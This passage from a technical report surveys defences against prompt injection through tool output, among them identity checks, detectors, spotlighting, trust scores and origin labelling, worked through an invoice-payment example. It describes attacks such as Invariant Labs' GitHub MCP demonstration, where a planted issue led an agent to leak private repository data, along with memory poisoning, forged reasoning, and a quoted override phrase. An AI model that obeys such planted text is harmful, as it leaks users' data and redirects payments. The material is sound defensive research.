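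A second experiment tested whether an attack still works after the browser removes the tool that delivered it. A tool on one page returned instructions for a bank transfer, the agent moved on to another page, and the browser removed the first page's tools. The attack worked in 80% of runs with no defence and in 70% when the browser removed the tool, because the text was still in the agent's conversation. It stopped working when the full scheme was on and the browser also cancelled the trust labels on everything the removed tool had returned. These percentages are rough, with 20 runs per condition, but the fix depended on labelling the text as well as the tool.

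### Internal tools in a taint benchmark

*Ghost in the Agent* introduces NeuroTaint, a program that checks the record of an agent's finished run for attacker-controlled data that reached a tool with side effects. Its catalogue of sources lists tool names in groups, such as web search, document retrieval, memory and browsers. One group, headed "Trusted/Internal", contains `internal_kb_search`, `internal_file_read` and `internal_kb` ("kb" means knowledge base). So NeuroTaint treats a company's own knowledge base as a possible carrier of attacker-controlled data, despite the heading.

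Ten of the benchmark's 400 scenarios form a family called "trusted-source / unlabeled-surface". The benchmark classifies all ten as cases where attacker-controlled data spreads, because its rule considers only whether the attacker's content reaches or changes the final action, not the reputation of the tool in between. Two of the paper's authors reviewed every scenario template against this rule before they compared any detectors.

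NeuroTaint found all ten flows. The comparison system, a version of Costa and colleagues' FIDES, found one.

The evidence doesn't show that FIDES missed the other nine because it trusts internal tools by name. Both systems received the same list of sources and final actions. The paper explains FIDES's misses in general terms, mentioning rewritten text, delayed reuse and influence on the agent's decisions, but doesn't explain this family separately. The FIDES version also flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, so its setup may account for some of the misses. The ten scenarios are better as examples of internal tools carrying an attacker's data than as a measure of how often identity labels fail.

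The wider results are relevant to rules that look only at which tools took part. FIDES, as the paper set it up, treats a path from a listed source to a sensitive action as strong evidence that data spread. It raised an alarm in 94 of 140 control scenarios where a listed source and a sensitive action both appeared but no attacker data passed between them. It also missed 92 of the 200 real flows. NeuroTaint missed 13 and raised 16 false alarms across the whole benchmark, though the same team built both the detector and the benchmark. NeuroTaint also works only on finished runs, so it could explain a wrong payment only after the run had ended, too late to stop it.

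### A stranger's text through GitHub's own connector

Researchers have shown the same weakness in real products. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the trusted tool was GitHub's official MCP server, which connects an agent to a user's code repositories. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so strangers can write part of what the server returns.

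The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and posted an issue containing instructions to an agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent

1. fetched the issues through the GitHub server and came to the planted one;
2. followed its instructions and read the user's private repositories;
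3. published what it found in a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The published text included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. Invariant Labs demonstrated the method on its researchers' own repositories and reported no real attacks that used it.

Any identity check would have passed. The agent was connected to the real server, the server's code was unaltered, and the issue was exactly as the stranger had posted it. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the attack did not exploit a bug in the server. The server could reach the private repositories because it used the user's own account.

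Since the server had no bug, GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* described the problem as having no obvious fix. Invariant Labs recommended continuous monitoring and a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, and it sells products for both. The rule would have prevented this leak by restricting where data can go, but the agent would still trust the planted issue's text, so the issue could still direct the agent's work inside the public repository.

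By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. This also helps the case for trusting a tool's verified identity. If a monitor distrusted every result and asked for approval each time, people might approve without reading, so the stricter policy would protect them less than it appears to.

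In ForcedLeak, the Salesforce case described earlier, the planted instructions also came from a source the company trusted, its own customer database. A stronger identity check might have stopped the data from leaving through the lapsed domain, since the domain's new owner could not have produced the old owner's private key. It would not have blocked the instructions, because the database really was the company's own.

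Companies have an understandable reason for trusting whole systems. Hirschberg (2026), writing for a security vendor in *Prompt Injection Through Tool Output Is Two Events (Your Screens Read One)*, observes that the purchasing department reviewed the whole system and the technical team connected it. Nobody did a similar review of the web form field where a customer types a comment.

### What identity is still needed for

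Defenders of identity checks can accept all these findings, because the checks establish which servers and tools an agent is dealing with, not whether to believe what they return. Metere claims only that the agent deals with approved servers and tools, and says outright that the scheme does not police the content that crosses an approved connection. It also does not stop an approved server from misbehaving within the tools it may offer. Aun and colleagues similarly note that a signature proves who published a piece of code but not what the code does. Even the clearance level in Metere's scheme covers only how sensitive the data sent to a server may be, not how far to believe the server's answers.

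In the Gmail example, one of the tools on Metere's allow-list searches the user's mail. The tool and its server are both verified, but the text it returns can come from anyone who knows the user's address. The allow-list still limits the harm, because a hostile email can't make the agent delete the mailbox. Such a list protects the invoice agent less, because that agent's job requires `send_payment` to be on it.

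So the findings are evidence against using identity as the only test of a result, but not against its other uses. Even a monitor that treats all tool output as untrusted has to verify that an approval came from the user and that a payment order is going to the bank. If a wrong payment goes through, the firm can use an authenticated record of which tool returned the account number to decide where to start looking.

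The supplier's identity may matter more than the tool's, though. Suppose Harlow Printing signed its bank details with its private key. The agent could check that signature whichever tool delivered the record, and an attacker who had only the supplier's web password could not produce a valid one. The signature would show who wrote the account number, which the tool's identity cannot do. The firm would first have to learn which key belongs to Harlow Printing from someone it already trusts.

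## The case for judging the returned text itself

The firm's register holds years of records that nobody signed. The firm can still check them by examining the text a tool returns and blocking it if it looks harmful. This requires no knowledge of how the tool works or who can write to its records. Unlike a label based on the tool's name, the verdict can change from one call to the next.

### Ways of inspecting text

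The simplest inspector is a pattern filter, which searches for wording such as "ignore the previous instructions". It runs in microseconds, but an attacker can evade it by rephrasing. *Utility Under Attack* reports tests in which a small set of patterns caught 14.4% of instructions aimed directly at a model and none of 250 written for planting in tool results.

A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples of harmless and malicious text. It scores each tool result, and the application drops any above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

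A second language model can also act as a judge. It reads the tool result, sometimes along with the user's request, and decides whether the text tries to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. In PromptArmor, a system described in *MetaPI* (2026), the judge quotes the suspicious passage, and the application deletes that passage and passes the rest to the agent.

Marking, often called spotlighting, tells the model which text not to obey without removing any of it, as PraisonAI's markers for external tools do. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version that puts delimiters around every tool result. *MetaPI* generates a random delimiter for each run, so an attacker who wrote the text before the run can't forge the closing delimiter.

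A trust score is a number rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so a memory system can use it to rank what it retrieves. The ranking usually combines how well the text fits the question with the trust assigned to the channel the text came through.

### What a good detector catches

Detectors are easy to add because they don't require changing the agent or its model. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors and two language models acting as judges on the kind of text agents receive from tools. The text came from two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office, banking, travel and chat tasks) and τ-bench (customer-service tasks). Liu replayed the correct tool calls to collect results known to be harmless, then inserted attacks and replayed the calls again.

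The best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless results. The two judges caught between 54% and 78%. Liu found no copies of the test attacks in the public training data he checked.

A detector like this might have caught the planted instructions in the GitHub and Salesforce attacks described earlier, which identity checks could not. The firm could also run a detector over every note and supplier record it already holds, including the many for which nobody recorded who wrote them. A monitor that tracks origin can't recover that information.

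But the choice of detector matters a great deal. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo at the same rate of false alarms. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. PIGuard also gave the harmless message "Password updated." the maximum maliciousness score, and at its default threshold, its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks.

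Even a detector with a 1% false alarm rate will raise a false alarm in about one task in ten if the agent reads ten results per task and the errors are independent. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports results for a worse detector. With the model gpt-oss-120b, the detector cut the attack success rate from 26.45% to 4.11%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 61.86% to 39.18%.

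Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and treated the detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who knows the detector can write attacks that evade it. Sometimes changing the language is enough. In *AgentShield* (2026), two widely used classifiers largely failed on attacks in languages other than English.

### Relying on the model's own sense of source

Marking depends on the model respecting the marks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally proves that marking alone guarantees nothing. For any marking scheme that keeps different texts distinct, some possible model reacts to the marked text exactly as another would to the original. The defence is secure if the model never obeys marked instructions, but the proof can't establish whether a real model behaves that way.

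Marking has had a modest effect in tests. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, it lowered the attack success rate from 26.45% to 23.29% with gpt-oss-120b and from 22.23% to 13.17% with Llama 3.1 70B. *AgentShield* reports that marking didn't help or made results worse in three of four models.

Models may still have some sense of where text came from without any added marks. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, tested this by giving ten open-weight models malicious instructions in different places. They put some in a tool's description and others in a tool's output, then repeated each instruction word for word in the user's message, with the same tools available. Adding up their counts for all ten models gives these success rates:

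| Where the attacker's instruction was | Success there | Success in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description (50 cases) | 744 of 1,497 (50%) | 1,127 of 1,498 (75%) |
| Tool output (24 cases) | 84 of 720 (12%) | 250 of 720 (35%) |

The models followed an instruction in a tool's output about a third as often as the same instruction from the user. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat tool descriptions as instructions and tool results as data. They compare the two placements and call the text identical, but they tested descriptions and outputs with different sets of cases. The description cases also worked more often when placed in the user's message, so their wording probably explains part of the gap between 50% and 12%.

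Models also varied widely around the average. GLM 4.6 followed none of the instructions in tool output, while Llama 3.3 70B followed 24 of 72, nearly as many as the 27 it followed in the user's message. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) found an even wider range across 32 model configurations. On average, they resisted planted instructions in 69.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 5.4% to 100% (Claude Opus 4.6). A detailed warning about tool output raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security vendor, and their attacks did not adapt to the model.

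An attacker who adapts can imitate the style of a more trusted source. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, even when it is labeled as coming from someone else. Their attacks mostly failed until they added forged reasoning in the model's own style to a web page, after which 56% to 70% of attempts succeeded.

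Even a model that always treated tool output as data would copy a false account number into the payment request. Syed and Yasaei tested only instructions, so their results don't show whether models are more careful with values from tools.

### Why a false account number passes inspection

Suppose `find_supplier` returns "Harlow Printing, account ending 9082". Harlow Printing may have moved to a new bank and updated its own record, or an attacker with the company's password may have changed the number.

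The returned text is the same in both cases, so the inspector's verdict is too. Like a monitor that labels by name, the inspector must either allow both payments or block both. A larger classifier has the same problem, and so does a judge that also reads the bookkeeper's request, because the request to pay the March invoice is the same as well. The cases differ only in who wrote the number, which the text does not record.

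The cause here is that different people could have written the same text, whereas with labels by name, one label covered different texts.

The firm could compare the number with the one it used for its last payment. That would catch the change from 4471 to 9082, but it would also stop every genuine change of bank, and somebody would have to ask Harlow Printing whether the change was genuine. It would not help with a supplier the firm has never paid. When the comparison does work, it relies on information from outside the returned text.

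Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, measured how well agents cope with tool results that contain plausible errors but no instructions. In one example, a tool returns the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but attaches it to the wrong store, so checking whether the amount is reasonable would not reveal the error. Across 118 data-analysis tasks, three agent frameworks running a GPT model succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with correct tool results and 59% to 67% of the time with altered ones.

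A second attempt often helped because, in the main tests, Tao and Yin altered only one tool result and left the source table intact. In a relay, the attacker changes the register itself, so a second lookup returns the same false number.

### False memories and the cost of ranking by trust

*Utility Under Attack* tests content screening and trust scores against false statements. Its author, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, used a memory system made by his own company, Quantify Labs, and a benchmark of questions whose answers are buried in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote a false answer and three short, ordinary-looking conversations that repeated it. One false answer was that a user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The 360 planted memories made up about 1.2% of the stored text.

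Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A planted memory ranked first in the results for every question, and the system's content screening rejected none of the 360 planted memories.

The screening combined format checks, searches for injection patterns and for sensitive data such as passwords, and a language-model classifier. In its best configuration, it caught 83.2% of malicious instructions written for tool results and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences chosen to contain suspicious words. The 1.5% false alarm rate in the abstract is for the version without the classifier, which caught 62% of the malicious instructions. Karunanidhi argues that a filter could spot a false statement only if it already had the true answer, which would make the memory unnecessary.

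The system's other defence is a trust score, which it applies when it retrieves memories. Leaving out some smaller terms, each memory's rank depends on

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust,

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and trust is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory therefore outranks one of the user's own if its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. The planted memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32.

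| Setting | *w*ₛ | *w*ₜ | Lead an untrusted memory needs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust score | – | – | – | 30.0% |
| As shipped | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Raised | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

The shipped setting made no measurable difference. The raised setting helped, but it sharply reduced accuracy when useful information came from untrusted channels. In another test, Karunanidhi labelled the memories containing the true answers as untrusted and planted nothing. Accuracy fell from 85.8% without the trust score to 4.2% with the raised setting because the system retrieved none of the memories it needed, and the model declined to answer in 96.2% of its replies.

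That test is deliberately extreme, because all the useful evidence was untrusted. Karunanidhi estimates that a system with 10% of its useful evidence untrusted would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. When the untrusted text was mostly harmless and contained no answers, the raised setting improved accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70%, partly because it also removed irrelevant text.

Even with the raised setting, poisoned text made up 8.8% of the retrieved text in the main test. Ordinary untrusted memories disappeared completely in the other tests, so an attacker who imitates the question's wording may do better than an honest outsider. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted channels, instead of lowering the scores of untrusted text, but has not built this. The results come from one product, one model reading the memories, and a non-adaptive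 attack.

A strict trust score could hide a forged email about Harlow Printing's bank details from the invoice agent, but it would also hide a genuine one.

### Inspection as an extra layer

Defenders of inspection can reply that it doesn't have to stop every attack to be worth using. Liu recommends detectors as a filter alongside defences that restrict what untrusted data can do. On that view, a detector should be judged by whether it reduces the harm that remains after those defences.

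It can do so for attacks that need instructions, such as those on GitHub's connector and Salesforce's agent, where no user had asked the agent to send out private data. An attacker who must avoid instructions is mostly limited to changing values in tasks that users already started. The false account number redirects a payment to Harlow Printing, but it can't make the agent send the supplier list to a stranger.

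Even among instructions, some kinds are harder to detect than others. In Liu's tests on BIPIA, requests for a harmless but unrelated task were the hardest. No detector or judge caught more than 39% of them except PIGuard, which had trained on that benchmark's data. *PARSE* (2026) notes a similar weakness in marking, which works on obvious injections but gives the model no useful signal when the attacker's text resembles an ordinary document.

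A firm that combines inspection with integrity labels also has to decide how a clean result affects a value's label. An alarm is a good reason to block a value or lower its label. If passing the filter raised the label to trusted, however, the attacker's account number ending in 9082 would pass and the monitor would allow the payment.

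## Carrying origin labels through calls, records and fields

When the invoice agent reads an email, the monitor records that an outsider wrote it. Origin tracking keeps that label attached to the account number from the email while the agent formats, saves and retrieves it, so the monitor can still check the number's origin when the agent requests a payment. Some designs label the whole result of a call, while others label the data a tool has stored, a single field or a single argument. With finer labels, the monitor blocks fewer harmless payments, but someone has to supply more labels.

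### One label for each call

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent around the coarsest of these designs, the call-boundary rule described earlier. A language model writes a complete plan for the user's request before any tool runs. The plan is in a small language with six kinds of step: tool calls, lookups of earlier results, questions to an isolated model that has no tools, conditions, loops and messages to the user. Ordinary software then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if a step breaks the policy. The planning model never sees what the tools return, so instructions in an email can't change the plan.

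SPA tracks both secrecy and integrity. Only integrity matters for a false account number, and for a tool *f* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ that part of the formula is

*I*(*r*) = min(*I*(pc), *I*(*x*₁), …, *I*(*x*ₙ), *I*ₒᵤₜ(*f*)).

SPA's labels need not form a single scale, so the original formula uses a more general operation, which is the same as taking the minimum when the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". The last term is the tool's own output label, written *L*(*t*) earlier. Whoever deploys the agent sets this label to cover facts that the inputs don't reveal, such as whether the tool reads from an outside source.

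The first term is the label of the decisions that led to the step ("pc" stands for "program counter"). Suppose the bookkeeper mentions both Harlow Printing and Harlow Holdings, and the plan looks up Harlow Holdings if an email reports a merger and Harlow Printing otherwise. Both names are trusted, but the email's author decides which one the agent looks up. SPA therefore treats everything inside both branches as untrusted, even an accurate record.

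Each tool also has a minimum label for its inputs, and one argument below the minimum is enough to reject the call. The firm would require trusted inputs for `send_payment`.

In the direct echo, the plan would read the email, ask the isolated model to copy out the payment details, pass them to `format_details` and pay. The email is untrusted, so the isolated model's answer and the formatter's result are untrusted too. This holds even though the firm marked the formatter's own output as trusted, because a result takes the lowest label among the tool's own and those of its inputs. SPA can work out these labels from the plan's structure without knowing the values, so it rejects the plan before fetching the email.

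In the relay, `find_supplier` receives only the name the bookkeeper typed. Every other term is trusted, so the formula reduces to

*I*(*r*) = *I*ₒᵤₜ(`find_supplier`).

This label again depends on the tool's name. As with Louck's allow-list, trusting the register lets the attacker's number through, and distrusting it also blocks numbers that staff entered. The rule catches a relay only if the tool's label is right, and no single label is right for a register with several authors. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that SPA relies on these settings, and that wrong settings can make it reject safe work or admit unsafe flows.

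They tested SPA on the AgentDojo tasks mentioned earlier, in 949 attack runs with gpt-5.4-nano. Attacks succeeded in four runs without the label checks and in none with them. Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so four runs are too few to show how much the labels contribute. When there was no attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

The labels should matter more for the attacks in this report than for those in AgentDojo, which plant instructions that a fixed plan defeats by itself. Girrens and Wang point out that a false account number can pass through a fixed plan without changing any step. In that case, only the label check can stop it.

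### How CaMeL and FIDES label a reply

CaMeL, the 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, also separates planning from untrusted text. One model turns the user's request into code, and a second model, which cannot call tools, reads what the tools return. According to Girrens and Wang, CaMeL tags each value with a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and checks that record against each tool's policy. A policy can require, for example, that a particular argument come from a trusted source. Such policies are more flexible than comparing labels on a scale, but the protection depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

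Aun and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a tool's reply according to the tool and the current call, and keeps no record of earlier calls. It would therefore do about as well as the call-boundary rule against the invoice attacks.

They describe FIDES in similar terms, but they had no FIDES code to run, and the algorithm that Costa and colleagues published covers more. In the earlier notation, *r* = *t*(*a*, *d*), FIDES labels both the arguments and the stored data:

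label(*r*) = min(label(call), label(*a*₁), …, label(*a*ₙ), label(*x*) for every item *x* in *d* that the tool may read).

Here label(call) covers the decision to call the tool. FIDES then gives the same label to every stored item that the tool may have written. Labels start with the stored data and pass through the tool, so the algorithm needs no separate judgement of whether the tool is trustworthy.

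### What a tool remembers

The extra term matters when an echo spans several calls. On Monday, `notes` saves text from an email, and FIDES marks the stored note as untrusted. On Friday, the bookkeeper's request is clean, but `notes` reads the stored note, so its result is untrusted and the monitor stops the payment.

To do this, the monitor needs a list of what each tool may read and write. If the firm lists all the notes as one item, Monday's email makes every note untrusted, including the bookkeeper's own reminders. The firm must then also count saving a note as reading the old ones, because the collection's new contents include them. Otherwise, when the bookkeeper saves a clean note on Tuesday, the formula would relabel the whole collection as trusted. Labelling each note separately avoids both problems, but only if the tool keeps its notes separate.

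The tests of FIDES didn't cover this part of the algorithm. Costa and colleagues wrapped each tool in a small function that labelled data as the tool returned it. They also used AgentDojo, which resets the agent's state between tasks, so nothing planted in one task could return in another.

Aun and colleagues call the assumption behind labels for a single call "invocation purity". It means that what a call sends to a destination depends only on data the destination may see. A tool that keeps data from an earlier call can break this assumption, because the label describes only the current call's inputs.

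They checked this with CaMeL's published interpreter, using the policy for AgentDojo's office tasks. They wrote the plans by hand and used no language model.

1. The first call passed the body of a private email to a tool that remembers its inputs.
2. The second call passed the tool nothing private, and the tool returned the email body from the first call.
3. CaMeL labelled the reply public, and the policy let the agent send it to an untrusted recipient.

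This happened in both the normal and the strict mode. When a plan tried to send the private body directly, CaMeL refused.

For the check, the person deploying the agent had to declare the tool free of side effects, because CaMeL's default policy blocks the first call to an undeclared tool. CaMeL doesn't verify that declaration, and a deployer could easily make it for a tool from a reputable publisher. The experiment shows that a wrong label can occur, but a single constructed case can't show how often.

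The study covers malicious tools that leak private data and did not test false data, so applying it to the invoice agent is an inference, though a small one. In both cases, the reply depends on data from an earlier call that its label doesn't account for. Private data is therefore labeled public, and untrusted data would be labeled trusted. The notes tool could cause this without being malicious, because its job is to return saved text. CaMeL might treat the notes tool differently, because a tool that openly saves notes has a side effect, and an honest deployer wouldn't declare that it has none.

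#### Giving stored data a label

Aun and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing what a tool reads. Their system runs each call in a fresh copy of the tool, which starts with no user data and is deleted afterwards. To keep data for later calls, the copy must send it to trusted software outside, which stores it with a label covering everything the copy had received. If a later copy receives the stored data, its reply carries that label too.

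In one test, a tool stored an item labelled as personnel data, and a later call with only public inputs retrieved it. The reply carried the personnel label, so the policy blocked it from being forwarded. When the test was run with stored labels switched off, the reply had no label and was forwarded. By the same inference as before, Monday's note would still have its untrusted label when the agent retrieved it on Friday.

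This works only for tools that run on the user's own machine, because nobody can make fresh copies of a notes service that runs on another company's computers. For such services, the system assumes that any reply might contain the most sensitive data the service may receive. In the tests, an honest remote tool tried to post publicly three times. This worst-case label blocked all three attempts, while a label based on the current call blocked one. An equivalent rule for integrity would treat everything from a remote notes service as untrusted if the service had ever received a stranger's text.

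SPA avoids the problem by storing results itself. Its motivating example closely resembles the Monday and Friday attack. The agent retrieves an invoice containing an attacker's account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the value, its label and a short description separately. The planning model receives only the description, and any plan that retrieves the value also retrieves its old label.

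That protects a number SPA stored, but not one the agent saved through `notes`. On Friday the request to `notes` would be clean, so SPA would fall back on the tool's own output label. If the firm had marked `notes` as trusted, the payment would go through.

Girrens and Wang tested delayed attacks by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of runs without label checks and 0.2% with them. AgentDojo counted two of the remaining successes even though SPA had rejected the plan. When the researchers removed the checks and also let the planner read stored values, the rate was still only 0.6%. They conclude that this attack barely tests delayed poisoning, so the low rates are weak evidence that SPA resists it.

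### Labels on records and fields

Labels on stored data don't automatically detect the relay attack, because the monitor doesn't observe the attacker's change to the register. If the monitor labelled the record as trusted when staff created it, the record keeps that label after the attacker replaces the account number. The register, or the software that connects it to the agent, therefore has to provide the label.

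It can do so for each field. Under FIDES, a tool's result may carry a label at any level of its structure, and a label on a record applies to everything inside it. The firm could use one label for the whole supplier record or label its parts:

| Field | Who can write it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | Staff | Trusted |
| Payment terms | Staff | Trusted |
| Account number | Staff and the supplier | Untrusted |

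FIDES also uses these labels to decide what the model may read. If a field would lower the conversation's label, FIDES stores the field's value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can read the payment terms and decide when to pay without seeing text that a supplier wrote. It can still put the variable into a payment request, and the value keeps its label.

Costa and colleagues note that some parts of an email deserve more trust than its body. Mail servers can authenticate the sender's address, and the system generates some timestamps that an outsider can't alter. In their tests, though, they simply marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. No attack truly succeeded with the policies on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without them. Those results show that the checks work when the labels are right, but a firm doesn't have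 a list of the fields its attackers will use.

ARM, the monitor described in *Causality Laundering*, uses a default with exceptions. A record *d* has a label, and the firm may write a map *ω* that gives particular fields a different one:

label(*f*) = *ω*(*f*) if the map lists *f*, and label(*d*) otherwise.

In the example, a contact record has a trusted name and an email address that came from outside. When an agent tries to send a message to that address, it passes the untrusted field as an argument, and ARM blocks the call. The simpler monitor in the same test allowed the call because the address had appeared in an earlier tool result.

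As defined, an exception can raise a field's label as well as lower it. Suppose the agent searches the register using text from an email, and the reply repeats that text in a field that the map lists as trusted. The exception would then override the call-boundary rule, and the direct echo would work again. Using the lower of the field's label and the record's label would prevent this.

#### Who could have written a value, and who did

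A field's fixed label can't distinguish the attacker's 9082 from the 4471 that staff entered. FIDES's finer label, the set of people who could have written a value, can't either, because suppliers can always edit that field and the set therefore includes the supplier in both cases.

To tell the two cases apart, the register has to record who actually wrote the current value. Many business databases already keep a history of changes. If `find_supplier` returned the account number along with the login that last changed it, the results might look like this:

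| State of the record | Account number | Last changed by | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4471 | Staff | Trusted |
| After the attack | 9082 | Supplier's web login | Untrusted |

The monitor can now pay the first and hold the second, though no policy based on the tool's name could separate these two calls. It still does not need to assess whether 9082 looks suspicious, but it depends on the register having an accurate history. It would also hold a genuine change that Harlow Printing made through the same login.

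GitHub issues could carry similar labels, because GitHub records which account opened each issue. A connector could mark a maintainer's issue as trusted and a stranger's as untrusted, instead of using one label for everything the server returns. A monitor could have used such a label to stop the agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration from acting on the planted issue.

Developers have started to get software that can carry and check these labels. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. A month earlier, Wang, Li and Tian had found no trust labelling in 21 production agents. Developers who use the toolkit must still decide how to label their own data.

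### Labels on arguments

A monitor also needs a rule for which parts of an action require trusted data. SPA rejects a call if any argument is less trusted than the tool requires. Suppose the bookkeeper wants the invoice number as the payment reference, and the agent copies it from the supplier's email. SPA would block the payment even if the account number came from staff, although a wrong reference can't send the money to someone else.

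*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor called PACT. In its main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should never determine the recipient.

One label for the whole call can't express this. In the harmless case, the recipient is trusted and the body is untrusted. If the page supplies an attacker's address, both are untrusted. The lowest label is the same:

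min(trusted, untrusted) = min(untrusted, untrusted) = untrusted.

A monitor given only this minimum must either block the harmless email or allow the attacker's email. Fan and colleagues prove that any monitor with one label per tool and one decision per call will make one of these errors in some settings.

PACT instead gives each argument one of six roles:

| Role | What the argument does |
|---|---|
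| Target | Chooses a destination, such as a recipient, web address or account |
| Command | Contains something to execute, such as a shell command |
| Credential | Contains a secret, such as a password |
| Content | Carries text, such as a summary or message body |
| Selector | Chooses which object to work on |
| Control | Changes how the tool behaves |

Each argument has a minimum trust level and may have a list of forbidden sources. Just before a call, PACT checks that every value *v* meets both conditions for its argument *i*:

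trust(*v*) ≥ minimum*ᵢ* and sources(*v*) ∩ forbidden*ᵢ* = ∅.

When the agent combines several values, the result keeps all their sources and takes the lowest trust level among them. Only an approved procedure can raise that level, and only for specified roles.

For `send_payment`, the account number is a target and the payment reference is content. The amount is harder to classify. A false amount costs the firm money, but the amount normally comes from the supplier's invoice, so requiring a trusted source would block most payments.

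FIDES and CaMeL can both set requirements for individual arguments, although the PACT paper presents them as making one decision for the whole call. Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows a message to depend on a web search, which is nearly the same example as the PACT paper's. PACT's main additions are a standard set of roles and a way to assign them automatically.

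#### PACT's results

When Fan and colleagues supplied the correct sources, PACT completed every legitimate task and stopped every attack in a set of cases that mixed trusted and untrusted data. They then tested it on AgentDojo with five models, where PACT had to work out the roles and sources itself. With the three strongest models, it stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. CaMeL's completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points lower at the same level of security.

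The drop from 100% to less than half reflects how hard the labels are to obtain. PACT drafts roles from each tool's name, argument names and description. To infer a value's sources, it looks for exact matches in earlier data, then applies rules for common changes, and finally asks a language model about unclear cases. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4%. In uncertain cases PACT chooses the less trusted label, so many of its mistakes probably block harmless actions rather than allow attacks.

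PACT does not cover two kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker persuades the agent to call a dangerous tool using only trusted values. For example, an email could lead the invoice agent to pay a genuine Harlow Printing invoice twice, with the correct account number both times. FIDES's stricter policy covers this case because it also requires that the decision to make the call be trusted. The second is harmful text in an argument that may contain outside text, such as a false claim in the body of an email.

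Roles don't help if the account number already has the wrong label. PACT labels a tool's output using a specification for that tool. If the specification for `format_details` always marked the output as trusted, the direct echo could still work. The paper's formal guarantees exclude this case by assuming that source labels carry through correctly. For tools that read files, messages or outside services, PACT labels the output untrusted by default. That default would stop the relay if applied to the supplier register, but with the drawback already described.

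### Where to keep the labels

A simple way to label data is to write the label into the text the model reads, for example by putting "untrusted" before an email. But an attacker can write "trusted" in an email, and *The Envelope Layer* (2026) warns that labels of this kind can be forged. The forged tool results described earlier exploited a similar weakness.

Labels are safer in a ledger, a separate record that only the monitor can change. SPA's planner doesn't see the stored values or their labels. ARM runs in a separate process from the model and keeps a graph of calls, results and fields that the agent can't edit. Claims in an email about its own text don't affect either record.

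A ledger creates a matching problem, however. When the model writes "account ending 9082" in a payment request, the monitor has to know which entry in the ledger the number came from. The systems discussed here use different methods:

- FIDES and SPA let the model or plan refer to a variable instead of copying the value. The monitor looks up the variable and finds the exact label.
- FIDES's basic version gives everything the model writes the lowest label in the conversation so far. This can't miss a copied value, but after one email, every later action counts as untrusted.
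- PACT compares the argument with earlier data. The model can work normally, but PACT may misidentify the source of a value that the model has reworded or combined with others.

Variables track origin most precisely, but the model sometimes needs to know what an email says before it can decide what to do. FIDES lets an isolated model read the email and return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept a yes or no because an attacker can influence only one bit. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to create a calendar entry, but one bit could be enough to make the agent pay a bill twice.

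A monitor can also cryptographically sign a value together with its label, so that another program can detect whether anyone has since altered either one. This is useful when several machines or companies handle the data, but it adds less within a single monitor that already protects its own ledger. A signature doesn't show that the label was correct when the monitor assigned it. If the firm marks everything from the register as trusted, the monitor will sign the attacker's account number as trusted too.

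### The three attacks under each design

The table applies the designs to the invoice agent. It assumes that the firm trusts the formatter, the notes tool and the register unless otherwise noted, and that every design after the first also uses the call-boundary rule. The last column shows whether the agent can still pay an account number that staff entered in the register.

| What the label depends on | Direct echo | Echo across calls | Relay | Staff's number paid? |
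|---|---|---|---|---|
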